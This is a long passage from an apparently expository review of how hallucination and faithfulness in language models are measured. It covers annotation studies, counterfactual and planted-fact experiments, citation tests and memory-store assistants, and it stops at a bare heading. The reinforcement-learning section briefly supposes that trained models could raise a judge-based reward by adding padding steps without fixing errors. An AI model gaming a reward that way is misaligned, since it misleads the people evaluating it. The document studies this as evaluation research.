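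Niu and colleagues count a detail as a hallucination if the prompt doesn't supply it, even when it may well be true, such as a remark that a restaurant takes credit cards. They justify this rule by arguing that models often get such details wrong, partly because their knowledge goes out of date, and that developers usually tell these systems not to add unsupported facts. The annotators gave these spans an extra tag so that researchers who want to allow true additions can exclude them. Another tag covers claims that misread blank fields in the business listings. If the Wi-Fi field was empty and the response said there was no Wi-Fi, the annotators marked the claim as baseless information, because an empty field doesn't mean "no".

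The annotators marked at least one faulty span in 43.1% of the responses. Baseless information was much more common than conflict, especially in answers to questions. The two OpenAI models had faults in about 14% of their responses, and the four open-weight models in 47% to 66%. All six models are long obsolete, but researchers still use the labels to test judges.

The rates also differed by task, at 68.6% for the business overviews and around 30% for answers and summaries. A judge tested on all the responses together can therefore score above chance just by identifying the task. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, built a mock detector that labels every business overview hallucinated and everything else faithful. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.71 on responses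 from Llama-2-7B, one of the six models. A leading detector that uses the model's internal activity scored 0.73 to 0.75. Dubanowska and colleagues attribute the problem to pooling the tasks, not to the labels, and point out that Niu and colleagues had reported each task separately.

Even within a single task, knowing which model wrote a response also helps a detector guess. For question answering, *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) reports hallucinations in 4.4% of GPT-4's responses and 51.2% of Llama-2-7B's. These rates follow the strict rule, which counts a response as hallucinated if it has at least one marked span of any type.

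### What the first annotators missed

Two annotators labelled each response independently, and a third reviewed it when they differed considerably. The two agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, and Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for it:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if annotators labeled at random but used each label as often as the real annotators do. With 43.1% of responses hallucinated, p_e is about 0.431² + 0.569² = 0.51, so 91.8% agreement gives a kappa of roughly 0.83, which is high for this kind of task. But annotators also agree when they both miss the same mistake, so a high kappa doesn't show that they found every mistake.

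The original annotators missed many hallucinations. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) refined the labels on the 2,675 responses in the test set. A language model audited each response, and the original labels were kept where the audit agreed with them. The audit disagreed on 1,546 responses, about 58%. Two authors then reviewed each of those independently and settled their differences by discussion. In 676 of them, the original annotators had marked nothing and the refined labels mark at least one span. Overall, the refined labels contain 1.68 times as many hallucinated responses as the originals and 3.1 times as many spans.

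One of the missed errors concerns an outbreak of illness. The source reports that it affected "100 people", 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the response gives "100 passengers and 5 crew". Both numbers appear in the source, so an annotator who looked only for unfamiliar figures would find nothing wrong. This is a misapplication because the response applies the correct total to the passengers alone.

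Yu and colleagues sorted the 3,540 added spans by the kind of error:

| Pattern | Spans | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalization | 1,367 | 38.6% | The source calls Turkey the easiest place from which to enter Syria; the response calls it "a common route" for joining a terrorist group |
| Numeric or logical inconsistency | 900 | 25.4% | "100 people" becomes "100 passengers" |
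| Inference stated as fact | 621 | 17.5% | The source says that a fraternity suing a magazine would need to establish damages; the response says that it can't show financial harm |
| Interference from prior knowledge | 286 | 8.1% | A plaintiff named "Joe Doe" becomes "John Doe" |
| Other | 366 | 10.3% | |

The numeric slips and the changed name are hard to dispute once pointed out. The Turkey example is less clear, because many readers would accept "a common route" as a fair paraphrase. Unsupported generalizations and inferences stated as fact make up 56% of the added spans, and whether an annotator marks them depends on how much inference the annotator allows. Some of the increase therefore probably comes from a stricter standard, not just closer reading. The label "interference from prior knowledge" is partly a guess, because the text doesn't show what caused the error. The guess is a good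 one here, since "John Doe" is the usual placeholder name, but a simple copying error would look the same.

The refined labels also call for caution because of how they were made. The reviewers mostly looked at responses that a language model had already objected to, and seeing an objection may sway a person who would otherwise have passed the response. The paper reports that the audit flagged 1,546 responses and that the refined labels differ from the originals in the same number. If both counts are right, the reviewers never fully sided with the original annotators against the audit. The reviewers were also testing their own detector on the new labels.

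They checked 70 of the responses whose labels they had left unchanged and found more than 98% of those labels correct, which means at most one error. This is reassuring, but the sample is too small to estimate the error rate precisely. If 5% of the unchanged labels were wrong, a sample of 70 would still contain at most one error about one time in eight.

In an earlier correction, RAGTruth++, two annotators independently reviewed 408 of the answers and summaries, and the number of marked spans rose tenfold, from 86 to 865. The later correction's rise was smaller, at 3.1 times, but its larger set includes the business overviews, where the first annotators had already marked many spans. Both corrections show that the original labels missed a large share of the faults, so a judge that flagged a response labeled clean in the original set may well have been right.

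### How often one annotator is right

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, measured their annotators' accuracy as well as their agreement. Their benchmark, TRIVIA+, contains 3,224 answers from three models to questions about supplied articles, and annotators labeled every sentence separately. The articles average 9,300 characters, and the longest has 94,000. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, rising to 89% when two annotators agreed.

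Those two figures suggest that annotators tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose there were only two possible labels and each annotator erred independently 23% of the time. Two annotators would then agree on the right label in 0.77² = 59.3% of cases and on the wrong one in 0.23² = 5.3%, so an agreed label would be right 92% of the time. With four possible labels, independent errors would coincide less often, so the figure would be higher. The observed 89% is lower than both, probably because some sentences mislead most readers.

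Chen and colleagues therefore collected several votes on each answer. In the first round, two annotators labelled each answer, two more joined if the first two disagreed, and another two joined if there was still no clear majority. Chen and colleagues then used the Dawid–Skene model, which estimates each annotator's error rate from the pattern of agreement, to identify and drop the weakest annotators. They collected three votes on each of the remaining two-thirds of the answers. Even so, kappa (in a version for more than two annotators) was only 0.46 for the answers with three votes.

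The annotators chose among four labels. "Supported", "contradicted" and "not mentioned" have their ordinary meanings. "Supplementary" is for text that doesn't bear on the question, such as "The answer is based on my understanding of the article", and it counts as faithful. Annotators may use it only when no other label applies, so a correct remark that Lindby is a ferry port would be labelled "not mentioned" and count as unfaithful. Counting supplementary text as faithful mainly stops graders from penalising a model for polite filler, which doesn't misreport anything.

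One worked case in the guidelines is a clear misapplication. An article dated 1 August 2024 gives a bank's share price "today" as 39.53, and the answer gives that price for 8 August. Annotators should label the answer "contradicted", the same label they would use for a wrong price. In another case, an answer includes the film executive Pete Docter's job title, which the article omits, so the right label is "not mentioned". Annotators may look up general terms online but not specific people, dates or events. They must accept an answer that the article supports, even if it is plainly false.

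An answer gets the strictest label given to any of its sentences. In one example, the question is when the Battle of Gettysburg took place. The answer gives the right dates, then adds that the battle caused over 50,000 casualties, a number that isn't in the article. The whole answer is therefore labeled unfaithful, even though the dates are correct and supported. Chen and colleagues also released the sentence labels, so a researcher interested only in the dates can ignore the casualty claim.

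By these rules, 35% of the answers were unfaithful. To find more hallucinations, the researchers had selected questions on which their largest model's answer shared few words with the reference answer, so this rate doesn't apply to ordinary use. The share was 27.8% for articles of more than 5,000 characters and 40.0% for those under 1,000. Annotators may have missed some errors when the articles were long. The mix of questions may also explain the difference, since half of the answers to one set of reasoning questions were unfaithful, compared with 14% for questions about Covid.

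Human labels are expensive, so researchers often use a judge model's labels instead. Chen and colleagues tried one such judge, and its labels matched the human labels only 74.9% of the time. They then used its labels to grade a second judge, whose prompt had the same instructions plus three worked examples. The second judge's F1 score was 0.93 against the first judge's labels but 0.69 against the human labels. (F1 combines the share of a judge's flags that are right with the share of hallucinations that it catches.) The two judges had largely made the same mistakes, and these counted as correct when one judge was graded against the other.

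Errors of the kind that people make lowered the same judge's score less than random errors did. When the researchers replaced 15% of the final labels with those of annotators who had disagreed with the majority, the score fell to between 0.64 and 0.68, depending on how they chose those annotators. Flipping 15% of the labels at random lowered it to 0.61. The disagreeing labels probably do less damage because they fall on hard cases, where the judge is often wrong anyway. Random flips also change labels on easy cases that the judge had right.

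### Faults inside a chain of reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a fault in the reasoning may not affect the answer. For *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had people label every step of such reasoning. Ten models, told to use only the supplied passages, answered questions in numbered steps, citing the passages. Half of the question sets required the models to link facts from several Wikipedia passages, and the other half came from logic exams. The researchers removed exam questions that depend on new hypothetical facts, such as which statement "if true" would weaken an argument, because the passage can't settle them.

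They define a step as faithful if the passages directly support every claim it introduces, or if the claims follow from the passages by valid deduction. This definition concerns the relation between a step and the prompt. Other researchers use "faithful reasoning" to mean reasoning that reflects how the model reached its answer. A model that relied on a misread date and wrote that date in its reasoning could be faithful in this second sense but not in the first.

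The definition also makes a bad deduction unfaithful, so Lindby response 4, which miscompares two correct dates, would fail. The categories mostly keep such errors apart from misused facts. Annotators chose from one list for the logic exams and another for the Wikipedia questions. The Wikipedia list covers what the paper calls grounding errors:

| Category | What the step does | Example |
|---|---|---|
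| Contradiction | Opposes an explicit statement in the passages | The passage says that the French won the Battle of Borodino; the step says that the Russians did |
| Confusion | Attaches information from the passages to the wrong entity | "Hogeschool" is a Dutch and Belgian term for a type of college; the step assigns it to Finland too |
| Groundedness violation | Makes a claim that no passage supports | The step has a film director dying in Rome, because his film is Italian and another passage mentions an embassy there |
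| Evidence neglect | Treats supplied information as missing, or loses track of a change | A passage dates the Circus Maximus; the step says that the passages give no date |

Contradiction corresponds to misremembering, and confusion corresponds to misapplication. Under the TRIVIA+ labels, the Borodino and hogeschool errors would both be "contradicted", because the same passage gives the Finnish term. Groundedness violations made up 46.2% of the grounding errors the annotators found. This category combines invented details, unsupported inferences and knowledge from outside the prompt.

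The list for logic exams has categories for reversing a condition, misreading an argument, breaking a stated rule and overreaching. It also covers some misused facts. One passage rules out Canada as a destination for a character, Berto, but a reasoning step has him going there. In another case, "almost all advances in genetic research" becomes "every advance", much like the unsupported generalizations Yu and colleagues found.

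These categories began as free-form criticisms of over 30,000 faulty steps, written by the language model Qwen3.5-27B. Software grouped the criticisms by similarity, and the researchers merged 138 groups into eight categories. In case these reflected one model's habits of description, Pham and colleagues repeated the whole process with Gemma-4-31B, a model from another company, and arrived at the same eight. The frequencies of some errors differed between the models. For example, reversed conditions made up 25.7% of the logic errors in Qwen's criticisms and 13.3% in Gemma's.

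The researchers chose 437 reasoning traces, containing 2,044 steps, for human labelling. Two pairs of annotators split the set. Both members of a pair labelled each step independently, and a fifth person settled disagreements after discussing them with both. Kappa was 0.82 for whether a step was faithful and 0.75 for the category of error. If annotators mark about 40% of steps as unfaithful, a kappa of 0.82 corresponds to raw agreement of roughly 91%. That is strong agreement for steps the researchers had selected as difficult, though a single step is probably easier to judge than a long response.

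### Right answers after unfaithful steps

Of the traces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. The figure was 51.6% for the Wikipedia questions and 47.3% for the logic exams. Pham and colleagues also found traces in which every step was faithful but the answer was wrong.

They describe two ways an unfaithful step can lead to a right answer. In one, the model fills a gap with something it learned in training that happens to be true. For example, one question asks for the main airport of the city where a footballer's team has its headquarters. Qwen3.5-27B reasons that the team is in Bromma, "a district of Stockholm", and correctly answers with Stockholm's Arlanda airport. No passage in the prompt states that Bromma is in Stockholm, so the annotators marked a groundedness violation. The model may not have needed the addition, since one passage describes another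 club as the team's "Stockholm rival".

The other route is self-correction. One logic question gives the principle that a seller commits fraud by calling an item sound while knowing that it is defective, and applies it to Wilton, who sold a bicycle while knowing very little about its condition. Qwen3-8B first treats Wilton as fitting the principle. Its next step distinguishes knowing little about a bicycle from knowing that its brakes are defective, and it then chooses the right option. The first step is still unfaithful, but the argument for the answer no longer includes the error.

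In the airport example the model added a true fact, and in the bicycle example it withdrew its misreading. Neither is like the strike at Lindby, where a misremembered or misapplied fact remains in a correct response. To measure how often responses with correct answers contain a distorted fact, a grader would have to count contradictions and confusions separately and exclude those the model later corrected. The 49.5% figure isn't broken down this way.

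The figure also doesn't give a rate for ordinary reasoning, because of how the researchers selected the test traces. Three judge models had labelled a pool of 160,000 traces, and the researchers picked from those on which the judges disagreed, to keep the benchmark difficult. Errors that all three judges catch are probably blatant, and blatant errors seem more likely to lead to a wrong answer. Excluding them would tend to raise the share of unfaithful traces that reach a correct answer.

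The annotators could see the correct answer, which may have had the opposite effect if they excused doubtful steps in traces that ended correctly, as a judge model does when given the answer. Nobody has measured either effect, so the true share for ordinary traces could be well above or below one half. Even though they could see the correct answer, the annotators found many unfaithful steps in traces that reached it.

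A high share of unfaithful traces can end correctly even when only a small share of correct answers follow an unfaithful step. Suppose 10 of 100 traces contain an unfaithful step, and five of those 10 reach the right answer, as do 80 of the 90 faithful traces. Half of the unfaithful traces are then correct, but only five of the 85 correct answers, about 6%, follow an unfaithful step.

### Judge models on the same steps

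Pham and colleagues then gave judge models the passages, the question, the whole trace and the list of categories, and had them label every step. The best, Gemini-3.1-Pro, had an F1 of 81.5 out of 100 for detecting unfaithful steps and 72.1 for naming the category. The models' scores were closer for detection than for naming the category. GPT-5.4 scored 78.5 for detection but only 58.4 for categories, and Gemma-4-31B scored 77.5 and 58.5. A developer who only wants to know whether something went wrong could use any of the three with similar results, but one who wants to separate misremembering from misapplication has much more reason to choose Gemini.

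The traces were chosen to be hard, so the scores probably understate how well these judges would do on ordinary reasoning. The selection also puts Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B at a disadvantage, because they were two of the three judges whose disagreements determined the test set. When two judges give opposite verdicts on a step, at least one is wrong, so a test built from disagreements contains an unusual number of these judges' mistakes. The two Qwen models scored 74.6 and 75.7 on steps.

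Judges detected errors better when they had a list of error categories and had to name the fault. When they had no list and gave only a verdict of faithful or unfaithful, Gemma-4-31B's score fell from 77.5 to 68.8 and Qwen3.5-27B's from 74.6 to 68.7. The list may have helped by specifying what to look for, and having to name a specific fault may have made the judges read more closely. The researchers removed the list and the naming task together, so the result doesn't separate these explanations. Either way, it supports giving judges a separate label for misapplication.

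Showing judges one step at a time, along with the steps before it, lowered Gemma's detection score to 67.3 but raised its score for naming grounding errors from 58.9 to 70.2. Qwen3.5-27B improved slightly on both measures.

Small models improved a great deal with training. The researchers built a training set of 6,915 traces from the cases on which the three judges largely agreed. After training on it, Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, scored 64.8 on categories, above GPT-5.4. It had evidently learned to tell the categories apart, but it was still less reliable than the large models at detecting whether a step contained an error at all, with a score of 68.6.

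### Training on correctness and on faithfulness

If unfaithful steps can lead to right answers, a model that earns rewards only for right answers has little reason to avoid them. Pham and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several attempts at a question and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. In one version, the reward depended on how closely the wording of the answer matched the key, with a penalty for leaving out the steps or the final answer. In the other, the model also earned the fraction of its steps that a small trained judge considered faithful:

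R_proc = (number of faithful steps) / (number of steps)

Two larger judge models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, then scored the faithfulness of the results. Each cell gives the Qwen score first and the Gemma score second:

| Size of trained model | Before training | Reward for the answer only | Reward for the answer and faithful steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 67.7 / 68.2 | 63.6 / 64.8 | 74.6 / 74.1 |
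| 4 billion | 77.3 / 74.3 | 77.7 / 75.6 | 78.7 / 76.2 |
| 8 billion | 78.3 / 78.4 | 76.1 / 77.5 | 79.1 / 79.8 |

Rewarding only the answer raised the smallest model's answer score on the Wikipedia questions from 17.7 to 39.1 but made its reasoning less faithful. Faithfulness fell by a smaller amount in the largest model and rose slightly in the middle one, so the harm is clear only for the smallest. Adding the reward for faithful steps raised faithfulness at every size and improved the answers a little further.

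The gains from the faithfulness reward are harder to interpret than the drop. The small judge that supplied the reward was trained on labels that Qwen and Gemma models agreed on, and Qwen and Gemma models also scored the results, so the trained models may partly have learned to write steps that these judges score highly. They could also have raised the reward by adding harmless steps that restate the passages, which increases the fraction of faithful steps without removing any errors. Human labels on the new traces would help settle this, but the paper reports none. The drop in the smallest model doesn't have this weakness, because training on answers alone didn't use the judges' labels.

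## Experiments that plant a fact and watch its use

Experimenters can avoid most of the labelling by writing the fact into the prompt themselves. They ask a question that depends on the fact, change one thing in the prompt, and ask again. Since they know which answer each version supports, a program can do most of the grading by comparing option letters or short strings, and nobody has to decide whether a paraphrase is fair.

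### Changing the fact

In counterfactual substitution, an experimenter changes a fact in the prompt, for example by moving the Lindby closure from 3–12 March to 13–22 March. A ship could then unload on 5 March, so a model that uses the dates should change its answer from "no" to "yes". If it still answers "no", it has failed to use the new dates, perhaps because it memorized the real ones. The test works only on the parts of a fact that determine the answer, so it can't check whether the model used the cause of the closure correctly.

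Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, applied substitution to answers that cite retrieved passages. They found a number or date that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false value, and asked the question again. They attributed the new answer to the passages if it gave the new value, and to parametric knowledge if it gave the old one, because the prompt no longer contained the old value. The old value came back in 1.2% of the labelled answers from the smallest of five Qwen2.5 models, 13.3% from the largest (14 billion parameters), and 15.7% from Llama-3.1-8B. In each of these answers, the model got a supplied fact wrong, even if the old value is true in the real world.

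How often a model returns the old value depends heavily on how the experimenter edits the fact. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, Qwen2.5-7B returned the old value 4.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for shifts of 18 to 40 years and 16.3% for shifts of 120 to 200 years. An early version of the experiment changed the text of each passage but not its title, so a model could read "2016" in the title "2016 Summer Olympics" and be counted as answering from memory. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates.

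String matching also handles open corrections badly. About a quarter of Qwen2.5-14B's answers reported the planted value, added the value from the model's memory, and objected that the source looked wrong. The program at first discarded these answers because both values appeared. Abbas and colleagues later counted them as use of the passages, which seems right for an open correction. However, when three annotators judged 120 answers without seeing the automatic labels, their majority vote disagreed with 20 of the labels. In 15 of those 20, the answer had followed the passage while objecting to it, and the annotators attributed the answer to memory.

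On the same answers, an entailment classifier scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing, at separating Qwen2.5-7B's memory answers from its passage answers, even when it checked only the cited passage. The classifier probably failed to detect that the number in the answer differed from the number in the passage. Abbas and colleagues argue instead that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it has written, but that can't be the explanation here, because their edit had removed the old value from every passage.

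### Removing the fact

The experimenter can also delete the fact and ask again. If the answer changes, the fact probably mattered. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the fact, but this inference is weaker because the model may have another source that is sufficient on its own. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) asked models for the capital of France. The models answered "Paris" both after a document that named Paris and after an irrelevant one about Canada, so the answer alone doesn't show where it came from. When the document named Tokyo instead, they answered "Tokyo", which they could only have taken from the document.

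An answer that survives when the fact is removed may still be one that normally comes from the prompt. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) used a classifier to estimate the source of each answer. When either memory or the prompt alone would have sufficed, it attributed 87.1% of answers to the prompt. If those estimates are right, most of these answers used the supplied fact, although the models could have answered without it. Abbas and colleagues found a related weakness when they measured how much less likely a claim became after they deleted a passage. This drop predicted the results of their substitution test only slightly better than chance.

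Removing the document is more useful for measuring how much a benchmark depends on its documents. In *MGAL*, a benchmark of questions about long documents, the average accuracy of 12 models fell from 0.73 with the document to 0.31 without it. Up to 42% of the correct answers (0.31/0.73), such as the well-known 2030 date for malaria targets, may therefore have been available from memory. A correct answer to one of those questions is poor evidence that the model used the document.

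In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) removed much less. They used 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, which give sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations and ask for new translations. For each sentence given, they counted the questions that need a word found in no other sentence. In the Pali puzzle, for example, only one sentence contains *hoti* ("is"), and two questions need it. They then deleted the sentence with the highest count from each puzzle and told the models to answer "N/A" where the remaining sentences were not enough.

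Scores fell only slightly. On the puzzles each model attempted, GPT-5.4 went from 0.433 to 0.415, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 0.397 to 0.311, and Gemini 3 Flash from 0.747 to 0.704. A small drop is expected because most questions in a puzzle don't depend on the deleted sentence. The low number of abstentions is more informative. The deletion led Claude to abstain on 11 puzzles, Gemini on two and GPT-5.4 on none, and Claude abstained almost as often when the researchers deleted a random sentence instead.

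On 21 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as high after a deletion as before it, even though it had judged in a separate request that the deletion made the puzzle unsolvable. Its score on the Cherokee puzzle rose from 0.7 to 0.9. The puzzles and their answers are public, so the model may have memorised some of them. But a solver can also rebuild a missing word from parts that recur in other words, and a puzzle's overall score can rise because of questions the deletion didn't affect. Each model also answered each version only once. For these reasons, Majmudar and Filatova don't claim to have shown memorisation.

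### A true fact about the wrong case

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MISLEADQA*, test misapplication directly, by supplying a true fact that doesn't cover the case in question. Their dataset has 959 multiple-choice questions. A question's scope is the set of details, such as an entity, a time and a place, that determine its answer. One question asks for Nebraska's minimum wage on 1 January 1997, which was $4.25. Changing exactly one detail, here the year, gives another scope with a different answer, $5.15. That answer is the lure. Each question comes with three contexts, which the researchers can show separately or in pairs:

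| Context | Nebraska example | True? | In scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | On 1 January 1997 the wage was $4.25 | yes | yes |
| Out of scope | On 1 January 1998 the wage was $5.15 | yes | no |
| False | On 1 January 1997 the wage was $5.15 | no | yes |

The false context is a copy of the gold one with only the answer replaced. It supports the same wrong option as the out-of-scope context, and the question and options stay fixed. Besides wage records, the questions draw on facts that vary by date or country, such as who was prime minister of India, and on different things that share a name, such as two townships in Ohio called Adams. The model chooses among the right answer, the wrong option that these two contexts support, two other wrong values and "Insufficient information". Pairs of annotators audited 150 of the questions, and both annotators in the pair approved 149 of them.

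To measure the influence of a context, Wang and colleagues first find the set B of questions that a model answers correctly with no context at all. The lure rate for a context t is

LR(t) = (questions in B where the model picks the lure when shown t) / (all questions in B)

Because the model never picks the lure on these questions without a context, a switch to it suggests that the context caused the change. The researchers tested six open-weight models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, for which B contained between 388 and 512 questions. The averages, in percent, were:

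| Context shown | Lure | Right answer | Insufficient information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | 29.3 | 56.8 | 12.2 |
| False | 75.4 | 17.9 | 6.4 |
| Out of scope and gold | 0.9 | 98.8 | under 0.1 |
| False and gold | 21.0 | 77.1 | 1.7 |

With the out-of-scope context alone, the models chose the other two wrong values only 1.7% of the time between them, so general confusion alone doesn't explain the lure rate. But one model, OLMo-2-13B, raises the average considerably, because it chose the lure on 72.8% of questions while the other five averaged 20.6%. Some of the answers in B were also probably lucky guesses. When Wang and colleagues took a 200-question subset and kept only questions that a model answered correctly under three different orders of the options, the lure rate fell from 27.7% to 18.4% for the out-of-scope context and from 71.1% to 55.3% for the false one. The effect remains,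 but the headline figures overstate how often a context changes an answer that a model otherwise reliably gets right.

Adding the gold context almost eliminated the out-of-scope errors, probably because the two statements don't conflict and the model can use the one with the right date. The false context does conflict with the gold one, and models chose the lure 38.1% of the time when the false context came first and 3.9% of the time when the gold context did. Both contexts followed the question in the prompt, so the first was also closer to the question, and the experiment can't separate the effect of coming first from the effect of being closer.

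### The same wrong option, two verdicts

A model that answers "$5.15" after reading about 1998 has misapplied a supplied fact, while a model that gives the same answer after reading the false statement about 1997 has used what it was given faithfully. The answer key marks both incorrect. It marks "$4.25" correct even when the model has read the false statement, although that answer contradicts the only evidence in the prompt. Because the model answers with a single letter, it can't say that it is correcting the source. A grader has to know which context the model received to tell misapplication from faithful use.

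Wang and colleagues also asked the models, in a separate request, whether each context applied to its question. The models identified only 62.4% of the out-of-scope contexts as inapplicable, although every one stated its scope explicitly. Gemma-3-12B identified 194 of 200, while Llama-3.1-8B identified 65. Even when a model had judged a context inapplicable, it answered with the lure from that context 20.3% of the time on average. OLMo again raised the average, with a rate of 62.3%, while the other five models averaged about 12%. Because the judging and answering were separate, the models may not have checked scope at all while answering.

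Instructions can reduce misapplication, but they can also lower accuracy. The researchers told the models to use only evidence that applied to the exact case, to ignore outside knowledge, and to choose "Insufficient information" if the evidence ran out. With only the out-of-scope context in the prompt, the lure rate fell from 29.3% to 15.1%. Right answers also fell, from 56.8% to 7.0%, because the models now abstained on 77.9% of questions. That is much worse by the answer key but clearly more faithful, since nothing in the prompt gave the 1997 wage. The instruction also did some harm, because accuracy with only the gold context in the prompt dropped from 98.7% to 91.3%.

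The false and out-of-scope contexts differ in both truth and scope, so the gap between them doesn't show how much each matters separately. Wang and colleagues would need contexts that are both false and out of scope to find out. Each context was also a single statement that gave its date or place explicitly. Long documents often leave such details implicit, which would probably make misapplication more common. None of the models reasoned in writing before answering.

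### Echoes and overrides

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, planted false facts in retrieved passages and sorted the resulting answers by their likely origin. In one passage, which answers a question about who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", the singer Tami Lynn becomes Anne Archer. The edited passage sits among four others that don't contain the answer. Three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters gave 2,350 answers under these conditions:

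| Setiawan's category | Rule | Share of answers | Relation to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | Contains the planted name or value | 59.6% | Faithful to a false fact |
| Override | Matches the original answer | 4.3% | Correct, but contradicts the passage |
| Hallucination | Anything else | 36.2% | Mixed |

The benchmark counts all of these answers as failures, because the model should have abstained. Abstaining is a reasonable goal for a system that must resist bad sources, but this scoring doesn't test faithfulness. No other passage contradicted the planted name, so a model that answered "Anne Archer" did what a faithful reader would do. The "hallucination" category is closest to misuse, though it may also include names the model took from the other four passages, or different spellings of the right answer. A person would have to read those answers to separate them.

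Without passages, the models answered only 12.0% of the questions correctly, so on most questions they had no knowledge with which to override the false name. This makes the low override rate less surprising. Setiawan concludes that misleading passages overwrite the models' ability to answer, citing their scores of 53% to 73% when the passages were accurate, but those scores mostly measure how well the models read.

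Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, controlled more carefully for what a model already knew. They took 111 simple facts, such as the capital of Australia, and first asked for each without any context. They then planted a false version, with Sydney in place of Canberra, among unrelated true statements in texts of 9 or 31 lines. They used two worked examples to instruct the model to answer only from the text. In other texts they planted the true version, to check that a model could read a fact it hadn't known.

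The study compared Pythia models, which use attention, as most deployed language models do, with Mamba models, which instead carry a running summary of the text. Both families had the same training data. At 2.8 billion parameters, Pythia repeated the planted falsehood in 650 of 666 cases and Mamba in 566. On 31-line texts and facts that both models had learned, Pythia repeated it in 264 of 279 cases and Mamba in 210. When the planted line gave a true fact that Mamba hadn't learned, Mamba repeated it in seven of eight cases, which suggests that it could usually retrieve the line, though this is a very small check.

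Sadi and colleagues treat a repeated falsehood as an error and Mamba's resistance as an advantage. But the models had been told in the worked examples to answer from the text, and by that standard "Sydney" is the right response and "Canberra" ignores the instructions. The same counts therefore rank Pythia first for faithfulness to the text and Mamba first for truth. The scoring program left any answer containing both cities out of both groups, so it would also have missed a model that reported Sydney and then corrected it.

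These were base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions, and they had at most 3 billion parameters. Planted passages also influence larger models. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, gave models passages that agreed or conflicted with their own knowledge, and varied the instructions. When told to answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 still used the passage, and its accuracy was 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible conflicting one and 71.8% with an implausible one. When told to use only the passage, it sometimes relied on memory instead, and did about 31 points worse with an implausible passage than with an agreeing one.

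### Misuse that leaves the answer unchanged

All these experiments detect misuse through a change in a short answer. They would miss Lindby response 2, which gives a strike as the cause but still correctly answers "no". Human annotators have found many correct answers that follow unfaithful steps. To catch such cases without reading the whole response, an experimenter needs some other output that the planted fact should affect.

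A citation alone does not show whether a model used the document it cites, because the response can have the same text either way. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that names Berlin as Germany's capital and cites a document that supports this. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from its training and then searched for a document that matched.

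Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how strongly citations depend on their sources. Their model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. They then added four words from its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's plot summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

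To find out how often the added words cause such a move, they subtract the rate at which the model cites the passage without them:

effect = P(cites the passage | words added) − P(cites the passage | words not added)

Subtracting the citation rate without the added words can turn an apparent increase into a decrease. When the researchers added words to passages that the model already cited for another sentence, it cited those passages 79% to 90% of the time, compared with 100% without the added words. Their main test used passages that the model had not cited for the claim, so the rate without the added words was zero. Adding the words moved the citation to those passages for 9% to 15% of claims in three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% in a set based on web pages.

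A moved citation is only indirect evidence about the original one. Once the cartoon summary contains the words "Heath Ledger plays the", it partly supports the answer, so the model may really have used it the second time. The test also doesn't detect when a model cites the right passage but misreports it.

For Lindby, an experimenter could ask what closed the harbour and check whether replacing "fire" with "strike" in the prompt changes the answer. That would show whether the model can report the cause when asked, but not whether it gets the cause right when mentioning it in passing in an answer about dates. A person or a judge model would have to read the answer to check that.

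## Tests of assistants that store facts about their users

In the experiments described so far, the fact and the question are in the same prompt. Many assistants also have a memory store, which keeps short notes about each user between conversations, so a user can mention something in March and ask about it in June. When such an assistant gets the fact wrong, the error is close to ordinary misremembering. It is also harder to grade, because software has usually rewritten the fact before the model sees it again.

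### Four stages between a fact and an answer

A memory system extracts facts from a conversation and saves them as notes. It then changes or deletes older notes that the new facts replace. When the user later asks a question, the system retrieves the notes that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes an answer.

Suppose a user tells an assistant that Lindby harbour will reopen on 12 March and, a few days later, that the date has moved to 14 March. In June the user asks when it reopened, and the assistant answers "12 March". Any of the four stages could have failed:

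| Stage | What could have gone wrong |
|---|---|
| Extraction | The system wrote no note about the second message |
| Updating | It extracted the new date but left the old note marked as current |
| Retrieval | The store recorded the change, but the search returned only the original note |
| Answering | The prompt contained the right date, and the model still wrote the old one |

A grader who has only the answer key marks the answer wrong whichever part failed, so they can't tell a developer which part to fix. A right answer doesn't show that the earlier stages worked either, since the store may hold a wrong note that the search happened not to return.

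### Scoring each stage

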